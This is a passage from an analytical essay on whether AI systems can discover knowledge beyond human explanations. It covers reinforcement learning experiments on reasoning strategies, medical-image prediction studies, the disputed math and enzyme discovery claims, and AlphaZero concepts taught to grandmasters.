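A weakness of the test is that many attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23 percent chance of being right at least once. Some of a base model's apparent range may therefore be luck, or faulty reasoning that happened to end on the right number.

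Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, review the work on both sides. In support of sharpening, they cite a finding that base models produced "aha moments" like R1-Zero's before any reinforcement learning. On the other side, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding correct answers can extend what a model can reason about. *ProRL* (2025) reports new abilities after unusually long training on difficult problems, and Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they previously had only separately. The AdaBack results also suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, although AdaBack uses human solutions during that training.

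These findings may be less contradictory than they look. A base model can commonly take each of several steps, yet be so unlikely to combine them that no realistic number of attempts would produce the combination. Whether learning to produce it counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. For discovery, it matters more whether training can produce a step that the model had no tendency to take.

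### Training on one strategy or two

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this by controlling which methods a model had seen in its worked examples. Their problems use arithmetic that replaces every result with its remainder after division by 11. The model either applies a list of operations to a starting number to find the result, or works back from the result to the starting number. Starting from 7, for example, adding 3 gives 10, adding 10 gives 20, which becomes 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 36, which becomes 3.

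Two strategies can solve either kind of problem. Forward reasoning goes through the operations in the order given, which is easy when the start is known but otherwise leaves the model with an equation to solve. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which is easy when the result is known but awkward otherwise. An expert would switch between them.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. They trained one copy on only forward solutions, another on only backward ones, and a third on a random mixture. All three then solved about 80 percent of such problems. The researchers next used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only correct answers. For comparison, they also ran reinforcement learning on more of the short problems. The table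 shows the percentage of long problems each model solved.

| Worked examples | Problem | After fine-tuning | After rewards on short problems | After rewards on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | find the result | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward only | find the start | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | find the result | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward only | find the start | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
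| Mixed | find the result | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Mixed | find the start | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

The model that had seen both strategies learned to match each problem to the suitable one, mostly within the first 40 training steps, and then kept getting better at carrying them out. The models that had seen only one strategy improved only where that strategy was convenient. They never found the other one, although it would have earned them far more reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in any of their experiments.

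The scores near 10 percent suggest why, since guessing among the 11 possible answers is right 9.1 percent of the time. On the awkward problems, the reward was probably reinforcing little more than lucky guesses, so it gave the model no indication of a better method. This is the loss of exploration that DeepSeek worried about, in a case where the missing method is simple and well known to people.

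Of the experiments described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that worked examples can limit what a model achieves. It also suggests a different remedy from DeepSeek's. The researchers removed the limit by making the examples more varied, and they did not test a model trained without examples. In a real domain, this remedy requires someone who already knows the second strategy, so it would not help where no expert does.

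How far the result extends to larger models is uncertain. The fine-tuning went over the same 2,048 solutions 20 times, which strongly favours one way of working. The penalty for moving away from the reference model had 50 times the weight that DeepSeek used, and the model made 8 attempts per problem instead of 16. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried 16 attempts and a heavier penalty, and the single-strategy models stayed at or below 60 percent overall. They did not report results with a lighter penalty, which would have been a more interesting test because it would have given the model more freedom to depart from its examples.

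In another experiment, each problem was a chain of parts, with the answer to one part needed for the next. Reinforcement learning improved the model on chains of three to five parts only if the model's worked examples had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could do the individual parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result on combining skills, and they don't claim to know why the results differ.

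They also tried to control for the model's earlier training. Each problem replaces the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols in a random order, so that the model can't rely on familiar sums. The control is only partial, because every worked solution begins by translating the symbols back into ordinary numbers, and from there the model can use any arithmetic and algebra it learned from human text. This makes the failure of the single-strategy models more striking. Their earlier training data very likely included many examples of people solving for an unknown by undoing operations, yet a short period of imitation training was enough to keep them from using that method.

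Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, suggest a possible way to recover methods that a model has learned but rarely uses. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and finding paths through a grid, they could tell from a base model's activations which strategy a solution would follow, before training anything to separate the strategies. They then trained an added input that selects among strategies. They propose using it during reinforcement learning to make a model use neglected strategies. They have not tested this, and it could recover only strategies that the model has some trace of.

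A stricter control would vary the text used to pretrain the base model. Researchers could train two small models from scratch on texts that differ only in whether they include backward reasoning, then give both models the same forward examples and rewards. If only the model trained on text with backward reasoning used it, the limit would come from the whole body of human text. If neither did, the forward examples would be enough to explain the failure. If both did, reinforcement learning would have found a strategy that was missing from one model's text and examples.

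## Whether learned systems have found structure that experts missed

AlphaGo Zero found a corner variation that professional players had not known. Such discoveries are easy to recognise in Go because every game ends with a winner. In medicine, law and biology, a model's surprising prediction can come from a real pattern or from a quirk in data collection. Specialists may also already know about a pattern that looks new to everyone else. To judge a claimed discovery, we need to know whether the pattern is real, whether experts were unaware of it, and whether people gained a concept from it or only a prediction.

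### Sex predicted from photographs of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict details such as age, sex and blood pressure. These labels were facts about the patients, so unlike the labels in TED's loan test, they did not depend on what experts thought the data showed.

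The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gets 0.5. Their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. Some other predictions were much weaker. The networks explained only 9 percent of the variation in a measure of long-term blood sugar. For heart attacks and similar events within five years, the AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator, but the test data included only 150 such events.

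The result for sex is probably real. Poplin and colleagues tested the networks on held-out patients from the two sources they had trained on, a British health study and an American eye-screening service, so the test could have missed a flaw that affected a whole source. But to explain the result, such a flaw would have to make men's photographs differ from women's within each source. The AUC was 0.97 in both, although the British group was mostly white people without diabetes and the American group was mostly Hispanic people with it.

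Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the finding that a learned system can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) took up the task in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* then reported success with a much smaller training set, drawn from patients with retinal damage from diabetes. It also cites evidence that eye specialists can't tell a patient's sex from such photographs better than chance, so they seem not to have known about the pattern.

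What people have learned from it is much less clear. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that mattered for each prediction, and for sex these mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so the main networks may have relied on something else. Even a correct map would show only which regions mattered, not which features within them. Yamashita and colleagues have since proposed features of the photographs that people could use to determine sex. Yet according to a later paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive, even with heat maps and quantitative analysis.

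There may be no single feature to find. Suppose the retinas of men and women differ in 100 independent measurements, each by only 0.27 of a standard deviation, which a doctor would hardly notice. If the measurements are normally distributed, any one of them gives an AUC of about 0.58. Combined, they are equivalent to one measurement that differs by √100 × 0.27 = 2.7 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.97. A network could therefore predict sex very accurately by adding up small differences, each of which a person could measure, without forming any concept that people could learn from it.

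### Recorded race predicted from X-rays

Poplin and colleagues' networks could also infer patients' ethnicity from the retina, though less accurately. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021; journal version Judy Gichoya et al., 2022) reported that networks can recognise patients' recorded race in X-rays and other medical images, even in cropped and degraded images where clinical experts could not identify it.

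It is harder to say what the networks found in this case. Race is a social category that a patient or clerk enters on a form, and it can correlate with anatomy, the hospital someone attends, and the machine that takes the image. The researchers ruled out some obvious explanations, such as differences in how common each disease is. But in 2024 William Lotter reported that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence a model's predictions of race. The pattern the networks found does predict recorded race, but part of it may come from the equipment rather than anatomy.

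As with the retina, people gained a prediction but no clear concept. They did learn that a diagnostic model could use information about race that no radiologist can see in the image.

A third medical case is closer to the two-sign example. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, and it outperformed clinicians. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, conclude that there are physical defects in the knee that medicine does not yet understand, but note that the study could not isolate them. If the defects are not among the ten signs in Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck, a model with that bottleneck could use them only through correlation or leakage.

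### Getting people to name what a model found

Ludwig and Mullainathan, both economists, wanted to get from a prediction to a hypothesis that people can understand and test. They applied their method to judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. In the data, judges jailed about 23 percent of defendants. The method has six steps:

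1. Build a model of the decision. One model used each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and another used only the pixels of the defendant's police photograph. Combined, they predicted the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.780. The photograph alone gave 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounted for 0.125 / 0.280, or 45 percent, of the predictive signal. (By a different measure it was 27 percent.)
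2. Check whether the model has found anything new. Online workers rated the photographs for features that earlier research had linked to people's judgements, such as skin tone, attractiveness and dominance. Others guessed which of two defendants a judge would jail, and were right 51.4 percent of the time. The known features and the guesses together explained only 22 percent of the variation in the face model's predictions.
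3. Turn the model's predictions into pictures. A second network generates an artificial face that looks like a real police photograph. The program then changes the face in whichever direction most affects the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it realistic. In one pair of faces, the predicted chances were 13 and 41 percent.
4. Ask people what differs. The researchers showed 54 participants 50 pairs each, asked which person would be jailed, and gave them the model's answer after every pair. The participants began near chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40 percent mentioned how well groomed the person was.
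5. Check that the description fits the model. Another 343 people rated the real photographs for grooming, and the model predicted a lower chance of jail for defendants with higher ratings.
6. Hold that feature constant and repeat. The researchers trained a new model on pairs of defendants matched for grooming. Among the 52 people who saw the new faces, about 22 percent of the comments described a heavier or fuller face.

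The third step matters because a heat map would not have been enough. When Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a model that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face, since age affects nearly every part of it. Altering the face worked much better, with participants picking the older of two altered faces 97.8 percent of the time and mentioning age or hair colour in 81.5 percent of their descriptions. Applying the same procedure to retinal photographs might show whether the optic disc differs between men and women in a way people can describe.

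The researchers also avoided naming the features themselves. An expert looking at altered faces might read an idea into them, as people do with ink blots, leaving it unclear whether the idea came from the model. When many participants independently describe the same difference, it more plausibly came from the model.

Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter. They jailed defendants with the heaviest faces 7 points less often than those with the thinnest. Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Still, grooming and face heaviness explain only a small part of what the face model can predict.

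| Used to predict judges' decisions | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Grooming and heaviness of face | 0.6% |
| Demographics and facial features known from earlier research | 1.6% |
| All of these plus people's guesses | 2.2% |
| Face model's prediction | 3.3% |

All the percentages are low because individual decisions are hard to predict. The gap between the last two rows measures what nobody has put into words.

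Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. Race was the only aspect of appearance that anyone mentioned. After looking at pairs of real photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about whom judges would jail were about as accurate as the face model's predictions. The staff and the model seem to have used mostly different information, because their guesses and predictions combined explained almost exactly as much as the sum of what each explained alone. However, 360 guesses from 15 people are a small sample.

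The correlations appear to be real, since the main findings held up in cases that the researchers left untouched until the journal had accepted the paper. It is less certain that grooming causes judges to release people. In a laboratory experiment, participants who played judge were more likely to jail defendants whose photographs had been altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced. But the participants were not actual judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have established the cause.

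This resembles the variant of the two-sign case in which experts respond to *b* without noticing. The face model learned from the judges' decisions, without explanations, and found influences that people who work with judges rarely mention, though nobody asked the judges. But "well groomed" was already an ordinary concept, and only its connection to jail decisions was new. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their method cannot produce a wholly new concept, because it depends on people to name each difference.

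### Features in protein and genome models

Protein and genome models learn without human explanations, by training on the sequences of molecules in living things much as language models train on text. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features, to look for biology in the model's representations.

In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou published such an analysis of a protein model. Many of the model's features matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Some responded to proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, in several cases probably by mistake. The researchers who built Evo 2, a genome model released the same year, also found features that matched known parts of genes. Most of the new knowledge in these cases was about where familiar structures occur.

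In early 2026, the company Goodfire reported that a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire described these lengths as a new class of marker for the disease. If other groups confirm this, researchers will have learned from the model a pattern they can measure and test without it, though the pattern is based on a familiar concept, length.

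Features that match nothing in a database are more promising candidates for new concepts but harder to assess. They could represent unknown biology, a mixture of known things, or noise from the method that extracted them. Someone would need to guess what such a feature means and test the guess in a laboratory.

### New theorems from a model trained on human text

Ludwig and Mullainathan distinguish "open world" problems, such as human behaviour, from "closed world" ones, where people know the basic laws but cannot easily work out what follows from them. Mathematics is the clearest example of a closed world, because every theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians may spend decades trying to prove one.

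In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and include solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The results came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The proportion it solved is hard to work out from these figures, because a family can contain several results or alternative proofs of the same one, and OpenAI published only what it judged significant.

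International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard some computing problems are, and a claimed answer to a question in operator algebras open since the 1940s. Another claimed result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which would be a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

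How credible these claims are depends on how they have been checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI translated the proofs of about 42 percent of the main results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid for the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about and that nobody had proved it before. For the other results, human readers have to check the proofs as well. The same article reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

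Accounts differ on what outside experts have confirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the panel has not endorsed them. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as responding that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results.

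Even if only the formally checked results hold up, they would be hard to reconcile with the idea that learning from human reasoning permanently limits a model to what people have already worked out. But they would not refute Silver and Sutton's argument about imitation, because OpenAI may also have rewarded the model for correct proofs. Without access to the model and its training data, outsiders can't tell how much each kind of training contributed.

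It is also too early to say whether mathematicians will gain new concepts from the proofs. A proof can settle a famous question with a long calculation that nobody wants to use again, or it can introduce an idea that changes the field. Checking a proof in Lean does not show which kind it is. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, which suggests that people may have proofs of some results well before they understand why those proofs work.

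### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in DNA data, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, too, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

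About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to two genes, one for a protein of unknown function and one for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Earlier studies had identified this enzyme, so Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and the other protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

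Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the system for four years and had made the same discovery more than a year earlier. The team had not published it, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. Hunt (2026) reported on the dispute on October 8 in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

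These statements do not directly contradict each other about who came first, since Anthropic refers to published work and Mestre's was unpublished. If both are accurate, Claude independently found something that at least one group of experts already knew. This is plausible, because the repeats are in DNA databases where anyone with the right search could find them. An independent discovery would still show that Claude can find structure missing from the scientific literature. If Mestre's findings did reach Claude through training, the result would show much less, because Claude might have been repeating them.

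Outsiders cannot settle this from what Anthropic has published, which does not include the exact prompts. A fairer test would repeat the search using a model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen group made its discovery. If that model also picked out the repeats, leaked information could not explain the result. The same problem could affect claims in mathematics. The Irish Times mentions a leading mathematician who had been using OpenAI's models to work on a long-standing puzzle before the company announced a solution.

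The DNA pattern is documented, but its function is unknown. Anthropic says early experiments suggest the system could be programmable, like CRISPR. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

Human concepts probably helped the agents here, because the repeats stand out to anyone who knows about CRISPR. The same knowledge may have limited the search. The agents had to narrow 200,000 genes to 20, and a system unlike anything in the literature might have seemed less interesting than one that resembled a famous discovery.

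### New results in old concepts

Limiting a model to familiar concepts need not limit its results very much, because those concepts can combine in an enormous number of ways. If doctors have names for 1,000 features of the body, there are 499,500 pairs of features and more than 166 million groups of three. Doctors can have investigated only a tiny fraction of these, so a model could keep finding new combinations that predict disease without needing any new concepts.

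In the two-sign case, the experts' explanations may never mention *b* because they have no concept of it, or because they have one and never thought it relevant. Suppose *b* is a slightly wide optic disc. A concept bottleneck that lists only the signs experts associate with the disease would exclude it, while one that lists everything they can measure in the eye would let the model discover the connection. Grooming is a real example of a feature that a list of the factors judges are supposed to consider would leave out, but that a general description of a photograph might include.

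Most of the evidence against a cap on results comes from models that did not learn from explanations of the task. The retina, X-ray and jail models trained on images and outcomes alone. Their results show that there was structure experts' explanations could leave out, but the researchers did not train matching models on explanations to see whether those models would have missed it. The mathematics and enzyme claims are more relevant because they involve models that had learned from a great deal of human explanation, but outsiders have had the least opportunity to check them.

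Models may have new concepts even if researchers mostly find old ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants could report only differences they could describe, and biologists recognise a model's features mainly by matching them to existing labels. Methods like these will nearly always produce familiar concepts, even if the model also represents unfamiliar ones. To show that a model has a concept people lack, researchers need to extract something that has no existing name and then teach it to people who can use it. A recent experiment with chess grandmasters attempted this.

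## What a self-taught chess program knows, and whether people can learn it

The grandmasters in that experiment learned from AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind developed after AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero taught itself chess much as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, and it could reliably beat the best human players and the best earlier programs. Chess suits this test because people have studied it for centuries and written down much of what they know. It helps to know how much of that record AlphaZero had worked out for itself before looking for knowledge outside it.

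### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They treated a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. A simple concept gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. A more complex one measures how freely a player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a strong chess program that scored positions using formulas written by people, and the researchers programmed another 116.

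For each concept, the researchers recorded the activations at one of the network's 20 layers for 100,000 positions from games between people. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the concept from those activations, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved at different points in training. The results show which concepts could be read from the network, when they appeared in training, and in which layers.

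The probes had to be simple because each of these concepts can be calculated from the board, so a powerful enough probe could learn the whole calculation itself. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done most of that calculation. Probes usually scored poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so the higher scores on the trained network came from what AlphaZero had learned.

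The scores for many concepts stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that one probe could explain more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's overall judgement of a position, and another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results. Many human chess concepts seem to follow from the game itself, like the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered in Go.

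Some concepts were missing or hard to find. Probes did badly on several pawn concepts, perhaps because there are many pawns on the board and the penalty limited how many activations a probe could use. Scores for threats and material (the value of the pieces each side has) peaked in early layers and fell in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or encodes it in a way a linear probe can't read.

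In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 percent. The researchers describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". They may be right, but the scores would also fall if the deeper layers encoded the same human concepts in a more complicated way.

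McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture in progress, because a separate part of the program searches ahead until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's network needs to anticipate the capture more than Stockfish's formula does, and the probe's predictions evidently reflected this.

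As with the knee x-ray probes, a good score doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. The network might instead represent something that usually occurs with the concept. The usual test is to change one thing and see what else changes, but chess concepts are difficult to separate. Moving a piece so that it no longer attacks the queen may also expose a king or open a line for a rook. There is also no agreed score above which a network counts as having a concept.

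Probes are limited as a tool for discovery mainly because somebody has to define a concept before a probe can test for it. They can show how much of human chess knowledge AlphaZero shares, but they cannot identify a concept that people lack.

### Finding a concept without naming it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such concepts. (The work first appeared as a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).) They write M for what the machine knows and H for what people know, which gives three categories:

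- M ∩ H, what both know;
- H − M, what only people know;
- M − H, what only the machine knows.

The last category is machine-only concepts, which a model represents but people do not yet have. Schut and colleagues also include new connections between existing concepts, and their leading example is AlphaGo's move 37. This makes the category broad, which matters when interpreting their results.

The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, represented by a list of weights **v**, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation in a position's list **z** by its weight and adding the results gives a score, **v** · **z**, for how strongly the concept is present in that position. If the concept is already known, researchers can look for weights that give high scores to positions people have labelled as examples of it. Without labels, they need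 some other indication of which positions might involve a concept.

Schut and colleagues got this from AlphaZero's search, by comparing the line of play that the program preferred with a worse line that it had considered and rejected. If the preferred line follows a plan, some concept should be more strongly present along it. They therefore looked for the weights that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ at every step.

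Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations at the same step of the better and worse lines, and *d* is the number of activations. Minimising the sum, called the L1 norm, tends to set most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.

For example, suppose a network has three activations. In one comparison, the better line exceeds the worse line by 2, 0 and 1 on these activations, and in another by −1, 2 and 1. The printed constraints would allow all the weights to be zero, so this example requires the better line to score at least 1 point higher. The weights (0, 0, 1) meet both constraints with an L1 norm of 1. Using only the first two activations would take weights of at least (0.5, 0.75, 0), with a norm of 1.25. The method therefore picks the third activation, the only one that is higher on the better line in both comparisons.

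Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. They also compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, so the weights are less likely to reflect chance features of a single comparison.

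### Teaching another program first

This procedure produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if another program could learn it from examples. For each concept, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained this version to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the example positions, then tested it on others.

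After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student did as well on unseen examples as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Filtering the candidates with this test removed 97.6 percent of them.

The students who learned from a concept's examples also improved on random positions, and by more than the students trained on random positions did. So the examples must have taught them something about good chess in general, as well as whatever was specific to the concept.

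### Comparing the program's games with human games

The researchers took two steps to favour concepts that are new to people. First, they started with positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly earlier version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker. (The later version would be expected to score about 61 percent against the earlier one.) Concepts behind such disagreements probably emerged late in training, so they are less likely to be elementary.

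They then compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games by running positions from both through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw board positions varied in almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. So the network represents variation in AlphaZero's games that it doesn't represent in human games, though this alone can't show that the extra directions correspond to useful ideas.

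For each candidate, they calculated

novelty = error when rebuilding **v** from human games − error when rebuilding **v** from AlphaZero's games.

To rebuild **v**, Schut and colleagues combined a limited number of the main directions found in each set of games. Suppose **v** is (1, 1), the human games provide only the direction (0, 1), and AlphaZero's games provide only (1, 1). The human direction can match the second number but not the first, which leaves a squared error of 1. AlphaZero's direction leaves no error, so the novelty score is 1. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they allowed. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

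The filter compares concepts with what people have played, which isn't the same as what they know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but avoid it because it is risky, takes too long to calculate, or would suit the opponent. Such a plan could be rare in human games and pass the filter. The filter helps narrow the search, but it cannot establish that a concept is new to people.

### A quiet queen move

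In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack Black's weakly defended king. According to Schut and colleagues, most players would capture on the h5 square with the rook (Rxh5) and try to break through. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to the first row so that White's pieces can regroup on the queenside, the half of the board where the queens start.

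Qc1 is the only plan AlphaZero found that keeps White's advantage, though it looks wrong to a human player because it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to organise a defence. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

Every strong player is familiar with the ideas in this description, such as regrouping pieces and premature attacks. But people seem to lack the ability to recognise that regrouping is better than attacking in this position. That ability could be a new concept, or a better sense of when to apply an old one.

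### Teaching four grandmasters

To see whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three phases:

1. The player tried to solve about four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations.
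3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers gave no verbal explanations, so nobody had to put the concepts into words, and they never told the players which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach in a similar way, by giving students sets of puzzles with a common theme. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
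|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, but its own counts give 9.) Together, the players solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two.

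The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that average, of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses that make a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that the reported figure would imply. A simpler check uses only the ten concepts where the score changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten would be gains about 5 percent of the time. The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

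The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The study appears to have had no comparison group of players who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement. Studying a dozen surprising solutions might also teach a player to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas and would be harder to influence this way.

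The experiment with student programs controlled for this more carefully, because some of them learned from random positions. A similar control for people would be to give some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then test everyone on the same concepts. If both groups improved equally, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not the particular concepts.

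Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and recommend a larger study, but few players are as strong as those they tested. They can't share AlphaZero's code or games, which makes the work harder for others to repeat, although the open-source program Lc0 follows the same design.

### New concepts or better calculation

A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, offers another explanation for the grandmasters' mistakes. Players often know the relevant idea but reject it because they overlook a critical move later. AlphaZero can calculate much more than they can, so it might find the right move without having a concept that they lack.

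The post discusses one of the study's puzzles, in which the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

This small difference matters because of a line in which White later gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White comes out ahead if the pawn is on h6 but is losing if it is on h7. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and so is sacrificing a queen. A grandmaster who knew both ideas could still have missed that provoking the weakness makes the sacrifice work.

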